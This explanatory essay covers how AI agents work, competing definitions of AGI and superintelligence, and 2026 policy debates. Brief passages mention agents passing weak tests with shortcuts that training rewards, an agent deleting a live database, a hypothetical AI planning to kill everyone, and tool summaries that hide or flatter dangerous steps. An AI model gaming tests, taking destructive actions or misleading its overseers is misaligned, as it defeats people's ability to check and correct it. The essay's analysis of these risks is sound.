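# How AI agents differ from AGI and superintelligence, and how fast agents are improving

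## What is an AI agent, and how does it carry out a task?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. An agent given a bug report, for example, will search the code, change a file, run the tests and, if a test fails, try something else. Most agents now in use are built around a language model, the same kind of system that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and analyse data.

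Agents also figure in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all of them. People often confuse the question of how agents relate to AGI and ASI with the question of how fast agents are improving, and treat every gain by agents as an equal step towards AGI. Whether that is right depends on what makes something an agent.

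### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The model works in tokens, which are numbers that represent words or pieces of words. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software turns the prompt into tokens, the model produces new tokens a few at a time, and software turns those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. On its own, a language model can't open a file or check whether the code it has written runs.

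The scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is ordinary software that surrounds the model and runs tools for it. It puts the user's goal into the prompt along with a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a web search. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the run, or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Bolin calls this cycle the agent loop, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single user request. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

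The scaffold also manages the agent's memory. Each request Codex sends to the model is self-contained, so the agent's only record of its past is what the scaffold puts in the prompt. The prompt grows with every step, and Codex replaces the long history with a shorter substitute before it overflows the context window. This can lose information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may not survive the summary, and tells users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. Claude Code also saves its own notes between sessions, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session.

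A program can use a language model and tools without being an agent. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance, such as writing an outline, checking it against some criteria, and then writing the document. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Some jobs require an agent because the steps can't be known in advance. For example, nobody can tell how many files a bug fix will change, or which ones, before looking at the bug.

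### One bug, step by step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and published several of its runs in detail. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, but agents still use the same loop. One run concerned Pylint, which checks Python code for problems and can flag comments containing particular tags. A user had asked it to flag two tags, "YES" and "???", but it flagged only "YES". The agent's task was to fix this.

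1. The agent wrote a small test file with a comment of each kind and ran Pylint on it. Pylint reported "YES" and ignored "???", which confirmed the bug.
2. It searched the code for the part that handles these tags. It muddled the options of the search command at first, then got the command right and found the file.
3. The file contained a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that required each tag to end at a word boundary. A tag made only of question marks has no letters to form one. The agent rewrote the end of the pattern to accept any non-word character, or the end of the line.
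4. It ran Pylint on the test file again. Both tags now appeared.
5. It deleted the test file and submitted the change.

The model wrote a short passage of reasoning before each of those commands, and it chose where to look, what to change and when to submit. The scaffold ran the commands and kept the results short. It showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time, answered any search with more than 50 hits by suggesting a narrower one, and cut all but the last five observations to a single line each. If an edit would break a file's syntax, the scaffold rejected it, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again.

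The plan came partly from people. The opening prompt included a list of tips, the first of which was to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. Yang and colleagues wrote those tips after reading earlier runs that had gone wrong.

The scaffold can also end a run. Yang and colleagues set a limit of four dollars per task. Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example with a limit on turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. An agent is asked to fix some failing tests. It runs them and sees three failures, then reads two files, then edits one and runs the tests again, and finally reports success, for a total of four turns. A limit of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit.

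In 2024, agents recovered from errors much less reliably than the Pylint run suggests. Yang and colleagues ran their agent on 2,294 tasks, and the scaffold rejected at least one edit in just over half of them. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of ending in a valid edit, but after a single failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Unsuccessful runs also tended to be longer, averaging 21 steps, while successful ones had a median of 12.

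An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with a plain command line and 18% with the full scaffold, a big difference given that the model was unchanged. Members of the same team later wrote a stripped-down agent of about 100 lines, whose only tool is the command line. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, it scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection from the same family of tasks. The 18% and 74% scores aren't directly comparable because the task sets differ, but the developers say models have become capable enough to do without most of the special tools.

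### A matter of degree

There is no sharp line between agents and everything else. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Later definitions add requirements, such as planning or working towards a goal over an extended period without a script. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties that a system can have to varying degrees, each graded from 0 to 5.

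Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure it on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. At level 3, it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At level 5, it has no oversight.

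Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. The grade depends on both how much the system can change and whether it operates in a simulation, acts on the world only through people, or acts directly on physical objects. A system that can only observe gets a 0 in any environment, while one with comprehensive control over a physical environment gets a 5.

Goal complexity ranges from a single goal that the system pursues directly (level 1), through goals that it must break into many subgoals and balance against each other (level 4), to goals that the system generates itself (level 5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating this complexity roughly by the length of the plan, compared with what a human would need for the same task. The time horizon, now a common measure of agents' progress, is based on much the same idea.

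Generality is the breadth of work an agent can do. Level 1 is mastery of one task, such as one game. Level 3 covers several quite different domains, level 4 covers most domains of human cognitive work, and level 5 covers all of them.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
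| Team of coding agents | 3–4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The chatbot and coding-agent rows show Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores for two systems that are now well out of date. The coding-agent scores are for Claude with tools in general, which includes coding. The thermostat and team rows are based on their descriptions of the levels, and another reader might place an entry one level higher or lower.

The thermostat is an awkward case for the scheme. It ranks above the chatbot on efficacy because it acts on a physical room, while the chatbot can only influence people. That ranking is fair, since efficacy measures reach, which doesn't require intelligence. The thermostat's autonomy score is odder. It may run all winter without anyone approving anything, yet it gets a 1, because the scale reserves that level for systems that automate a single task. The autonomy scale therefore measures some breadth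 as well as independence. The scheme also has a gap for coding agents. An agent that deletes a company's live database has acted directly, with no person in between, but it hasn't touched a physical object, so none of the three kinds of environment quite fits.

Still, the scheme is right to separate the four properties, because a system can score high on some and low on others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's driverless car a 4 for autonomy and a 4 for efficacy, both higher than Claude's scores with tools, but only a 2 for generality, which is lower than Claude's. Arguments about AGI are mostly about generality, so a system can improve a lot on the other three scales without getting any closer to AGI.

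An agent's autonomy depends largely on what its users allow. In Claude Code, for example, a user can switch modes by pressing a key. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and the agent otherwise carries on. The model and its abilities are the same in both modes.

In a team of agents, one model usually splits up the task, hands the pieces to others and combines their results. In Claude Code, each helper has its own context window and returns only a summary, so the main agent's prompt stays short. This lets a team take on bigger jobs than one agent could keep track of. It does not by itself make the system more general, because copies of a model that is poor at some kind of work will probably still be poor at it when they work together.

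### What "agentic AI" means

Some people use "agentic AI" only for teams of agents like these. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them with some independence, uses tools when a goal requires them, and adjusts when its inputs or circumstances change. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agentic AI as generally a system of several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

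The OECD arrived at this by comparing 18 existing sources. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, most mention autonomy, and many mention influence on the environment and adaptiveness, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* in the trade publication PPC Land. The OECD paper also distinguishes autonomy, which is acting without direct human involvement, from agency, which requires a system to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt its strategy. A thermostat has autonomy in this sense but no agency. The Pylint agent also had rather little agency by that standard, since its goal came from a bug report.

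The OECD defines four levels of autonomy in how a system acts: it only recommends actions, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person steps in, or acts with no human involvement. Claude Code's manual mode is at the second level.

Usage outside the OECD is mixed. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, also lists orchestrated collaboration between agents as a feature that definitions of agentic AI share. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for everything from fixed workflows to fully independent agents, and calls Claude Code an "agentic assistant" even when it works alone. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares several public bodies' definitions, including guidance from Singapore, New South Wales and the UK's data protection regulator. A product labelled "agentic" may therefore be a team of agents, a single agent, or a fixed workflow that includes a language model.

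### Scoring agents and training them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The Pylint bug comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from twelve Python packages. An agent solves a problem if all the relevant tests pass with its changes in place.

That makes these verifiable tasks, meaning a program can check the result quickly without a person having to judge it. Much other work, such as advising a client or planning a campaign, has no such check. Even in software, tests can miss problems. The Pylint fix passed, but it differed from the one Pylint's developers had adopted, and Yang and colleagues thought it might have side effects that the tests wouldn't catch. In another of their runs, the agent passed the tests but wrote new code to do something an existing function already did, which could make the software harder to maintain.

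In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, which documents one training system, describes the cycle for software tasks. An agent inspects, edits and tests code in a sealed-off environment until it submits a change or runs out of turns or time. A grader applies the change and runs tests to check whether those that failed before now pass and those that passed before still do. The system then uses the record of the run and its grade to train the model.

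Tests can thus be used both to measure an agent and to train it. A weak test does harm in both uses, because training favours whatever passes. Good tests are harder to write for larger tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, 2026) examines agents that take on whole projects, such as building the messaging service Slack from scratch or writing a C compiler, where the checker has to distinguish a working program from a convincing shortcut.

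## What do AGI and ASI mean, and where do the definitions disagree?

AGI is roughly defined as human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. This leaves open questions such as which humans to compare with, how many tasks count as "most", and whether the system has to work unsupervised. Researchers have answered these questions very differently, and a system can pass one test for AGI while failing another badly.

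### Goals in every possible environment

The most mathematical definition makes no reference to humans at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a formal, objective measure that would apply to any machine. Their idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

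- π is the agent, which here means any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
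- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only two environments, one needing 3 bits to describe and the other 10. An agent that gets full reward in the simple one and none in the complex one scores 1/8, or 0.125. An agent that gets half the reward in the simple one and full reward in the complex one scores about 0.063. The first agent therefore counts as about twice as intelligent, even though it fails completely in the complex environment.

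Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems fair, since the environments people care about may not be the simple ones.

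The measure is also hard to use. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), it is only asymptotically computable, which means a computer can get closer and closer to the true value without ever being sure of reaching it. And because the measure has no threshold for AGI, it can be used to rank two agents but not to decide whether either is generally intelligent.

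### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires a system to do most paid work better than the people who do it now.

An advantage of this definition is that it concerns something that matters to people who don't care about intelligence as such. But the charter doesn't explain how to count "most", and counting occupations, hours or wages could give three different answers. A good deal of paid work is also physical, so on a literal reading AGI might require capable robots. The threshold also changes over time, because once machines do a job cheaply, that job makes up a smaller share of what people pay for. The charter also requires autonomy, so a system that could do all of this work but needed a person to approve each step wouldn't qualify.

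### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view of autonomy. It rates a system on performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard).

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
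| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None in 2023; this would be ASI |

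A general system must meet the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In April 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still classified the AI systems of about 2024 as "Emerging AGI".

Level 2 requires more than any one person could manage. Across most cognitive work, a system has to match typical people who have the relevant skill, such as a typical lawyer at law and a typical translator at translation.

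Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people and the system share the work:

| Autonomy level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over small parts |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance |
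| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy |

The word "agent" on this scale is much narrower than the usual meaning, since most coding agents would sit a level or two lower.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, praises the framework for stating exactly what role generality and autonomy play. It criticizes the percentiles, which need more detail before anyone could apply them, and the lack of a fixed procedure for revising the levels. An AI laboratory also wrote the framework and helps choose the benchmarks.

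Another complaint is that definitions class every system as either "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with the five degrees of generality that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

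*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile in its thinking, and at least as proficient, as a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from mental test results. The theory has one general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and formed ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

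| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

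These scores predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and today's best models would presumably score well above 57%. None of that increase could come from mathematics or from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already had full marks. A model could progress from solving textbook problems to proving new theorems without raising its score.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests, including this one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a new list of cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The lack of human comparisons is the more serious problem, because a percentage of an ideal adult's score is hard to interpret without knowing how real adults do on the same questions.

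### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom describes three forms it could take. The first does what a human mind does, only much faster. The second consists of many lesser minds that together outperform any existing group. The third is better at thinking than people are, in the way that people are better at thinking than other animals.

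Definitions of ASI disagree mostly about how capable a system must be. The top level of Morris and colleagues' scale requires a system to outperform every human, but not by any particular margin. Some researchers set a much higher standard than Bostrom does by comparing the system with large organisations, which can do things no individual can, such as design an airliner.

The boundary between AGI and ASI isn't fixed either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions, one of which limits "AGI" to AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Morris and colleagues would call that ASI.

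People also describe superintelligence in quantities that no test could measure. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Percentiles can't express that, because they stop at 100. Legg and Hutter's measure could in principle, but its scores can't exceed 1, so nothing could score a thousand times higher than a human who scored above 0.001.

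### One system, five verdicts

A system could be as good as the best human mathematicians and programmers, write well, and know a great deal. It could still remember almost nothing between sessions and barely get better at a job by doing it.

Universal intelligence depends heavily on learning, because the agent starts out knowing nothing about which environment it is in. The system would do well in environments whose rules it could work out within one session, and badly in those that took long experience to learn. It would get a score, but the score would not determine whether it was AGI.

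The system probably would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. Mathematics and programming are valuable, but they are a small part of the work people pay for, and in most jobs a worker spends months learning how a particular employer, client or patient differs from the textbook case. If the system did outperform people at most paid work, it would count as AGI under the charter despite its poor memory.

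Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, the system is at least a Virtuoso in mathematics and programming taken alone. As a general system it is at least Emerging, and it might be Competent, since that level only requires matching skilled adults on most tasks. A strict assessor would stop at Emerging, because learning new skills is one of the abilities the scheme lists.

The system is clearly not AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' test. It scores zero for storing memories, so even full marks everywhere else would bring it to only 90%. It also doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it is far from being superhuman in virtually all domains.

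| Definition | Verdict on the mathematician-programmer |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | A score, with no threshold for AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not AGI |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI, perhaps Competent AGI |
| A Definition of AGI | Not AGI; at most 90% |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Not superintelligent |

### Jaggedness

These verdicts differ because the system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. GPT-5's scores had the same pattern, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories.

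People's abilities are uneven too, but much less so. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, which is why psychologists' models include a general factor and why a short test can reveal a lot about a person. We would assume that a brilliant mathematician could remember last week, but with an AI we have to check, because a high score in one area is much weaker evidence about the rest.

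Each definition turns a profile of abilities into a single judgement, and the definitions weight those abilities differently. The weights wouldn't matter for a system that was equally good at everything, but if a system's abilities are uneven, its weighted average can fall anywhere between its worst score and its best. GPT-5 scores 57% if all ten abilities count equally, 100% if only mathematics and literacy count, and 0% if only storing memories counts.

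Even with equal weights, the kind of average matters. In an ordinary average, a high score can make up for a low one. A geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because a single zero makes the whole product zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for how balanced the abilities are, as an alternative to Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

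Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Verdicts can also change suddenly. If the mathematician-programmer's only weakness were the lack of a working long-term memory, gaining one would be enough to take it from failing Hendrycks and colleagues' test to passing.

### Has anyone built AGI?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a claim that the model qualifies as AGI. Brockman was more hedged in the fuller quotations in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When asked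 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI does gain from the association, but that doesn't make the claim false, and there is a decent case for it. No human is good at everything, so it would be odd to require that of a machine before calling it generally intelligent. A person with severe amnesia can still reason, converse and solve unfamiliar problems, and most people would call that person intelligent. Agents can also make up for some of what they forget by keeping notes. On Morris and colleagues' scale, ChatGPT already counted as AGI, though only at the "Emerging" level.

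The case against is that general intelligence includes being able to become good at something new, and stay good at it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI developers use strengths in some areas to hide weaknesses in others, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a file of reminders helps an agent that can't form memories, but it is a poor substitute for the skill a person builds up over months in a job. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* notes that their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. So people who disagree about much else in AI agreed in October 2025 that GPT-5 fell well short of AGI. Their verdict on GPT-5 doesn't settle the matter for Astra. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from May 2026, also treats AGI as still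 ahead, but it too came out before Astra.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the model alone or together with its scaffold, and whether "general" means most abilities or all the important ones. Marcus's 2022 definition also requires reliability comparable to that of human intelligence, so a system that passed every test of ability once could still fall short of it.

The claim that AGI exists is reasonable if the term means broad competence at cognitive tasks. It is much weaker under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the remarks quoted above, Brockman didn't claim that Astra meets that standard, and launch-day benchmark scores couldn't establish that it does, because the standard covers the whole economy.

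### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Giella, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans set, so it would include an email spam filter.

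The new name already had a meaning, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* shortly before Trump signed the order. The White House defends the change by arguing that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. That may well be true of the best models, but the order also applies the new name to the weakest ones.

The order covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. But it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

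Agencies have mostly complied. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, though half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence". Readers of federal documents now can't tell from the term "super intelligence" alone whether it means a hypothetical system beyond human ability or ordinary software.

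### A ban on superintelligence, and on what might lead to it

In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence. Their definition is much narrower than the executive order's but much broader than Bostrom's. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and AI that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

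The word "match" makes the Act's definition cover AGI as well, and "a broad range" is a lower bar than "virtually all". The difference between matching and exceeding is easy to miss, and the Associated Press report, Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the target as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If Astra is AGI, the Act would seem to ban it.

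The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion article. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

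The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the ban would cover systems already in use. Reason also cites a November 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The sponsors might reply that waiting for proof of superintelligence would mean acting too late. That is a reasonable case for regulating the traits early, but not for treating them as superintelligence.

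Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposed the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban on artificial superintelligence would be permanent and unilateral (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against "artificial superintelligence systems", but bills of that kind rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

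The mathematician-programmer would probably fall under the American bill's ban even if a court decided that its abilities weren't broad enough to match a human's. The ban requires only one precursor trait, and a system that good at programming could have the trait of greatly accelerating AI research.

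## Can a system be an agent without being AGI, or superintelligent without being an agent?

A system can be an agent without being AGI. A self-driving car pursues a goal over many steps without anyone approving each turn, but it can only drive. It is harder to say whether a system could be superintelligent without being an agent, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The usual definitions allow it. Bostrom's, for example, is about how well an intellect performs and doesn't require it to act. People disagree about whether anyone would build such a system when they could build an agent instead, and whether it would stay a non-agent for long.

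### Eight combinations

If autonomy, generality and level of ability can each be low or high, there are eight combinations. In this table, high autonomy means that the system acts without a person approving each step, and "superhuman" means better than every human at the tasks in question.

| Autonomy | Range of tasks | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Narrow | Human level or below | A voice assistant that sets timers |
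| Low | Narrow | Superhuman | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| High | Narrow | Human level or below | A self-driving car |
| High | Narrow | Superhuman | AlphaGo during a match of Go |
| Low | Broad | Human level or below | A chatbot that only answers questions |
| Low | Broad | Superhuman | None yet; "tool AGI" and Scientist AI are proposals |
| High | Broad | Human level or below | A general-purpose agent, such as Claude with tools |
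| High | Broad | Superhuman | None yet; a superintelligent agent |

Existing systems fill six of the eight rows, so the three properties vary separately among them. But people argue about the two empty rows. A non-agent can have superhuman ability, like AlphaFold, or great breadth, like a chatbot, but this doesn't prove that one could have both.

A system can have some parts of autonomy without others. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. AlphaGo has a goal, to win, and chooses every move without help, but its affordances are only the legal moves on a board.

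The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, needs no oversight, and can learn new skills. By this definition, an AGI must be an agent. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so they allow for an AGI that isn't an agent, but this part of the disagreement is only about how to define AGI.

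Aguirre includes autonomy because the combination of all three properties is what makes humans so effective and would let machines replace them wholesale. His policy proposal also depends on the properties being separable. He wants the strictest legal liability for systems that have all three, and lighter rules for systems that lack one, such as a self-driving car, a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, or a capable general system that is "passive".

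OpenAI has used a scale that puts agents on the way to something greater. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

Level 2 measures ability, level 3 measures autonomy, and level 5 measures the scale of the work, so a system may not have to reach them in order. AlphaFold was helping biologists make discoveries years before anyone had a useful general agent, so it did some of what level 4 describes without reaching level 3. The levels make sense as a company's plan for its products, but they are weak evidence that agents are a necessary stage on the way to AGI.

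### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of future AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays the best route, and the driver is free to ask for another.

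*Tools versus agents* compares Karnofsky's descriptions of a tool and an agent, each written as a short set of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool presents a summary of the calculation, including the action, its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. In most software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can decide what comes after it. Karnofsky expected AGI to work this way by default.

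*Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher. With a tool, a person could read both plans and reject the first.

That safeguard depends on how well the summary describes the plan. Anyone can spot "kill everyone", but the danger in a plan with ten thousand steps might be in a step that the summary leaves out. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, credits this objection to Stuart Armstrong, who noted that a summary might also present a suggestion in the most attractive light. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

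The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, calling such a system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, his main points included that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously how AGI should or will be developed.

Karnofsky's picture fit the chatbots of 2023 well. They were much more general than Google Maps, but they mostly responded only when asked. Then developers put the same kind of model in a loop with tools. He was right that calculation and action are separate steps, but that separation also makes it easy to add the action back.

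### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general ability doesn't have to be inside any single system. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. The collection is general because it includes services that develop new services. If a client asks for something that no existing service can do, the development services interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test a stable product that does that one job, and upgrade it after seeing how it performs.

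A service can know a great deal without having broad goals. Drexler's example is a translator with superhuman knowledge of chemistry, psychology and history. Its task is finished once it has turned one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, they will tend to remove any computation that doesn't help with translation. He argues that people can also automate AI research one task at a time, with each improvement feeding into the next, without needing an agent that rewrites itself.

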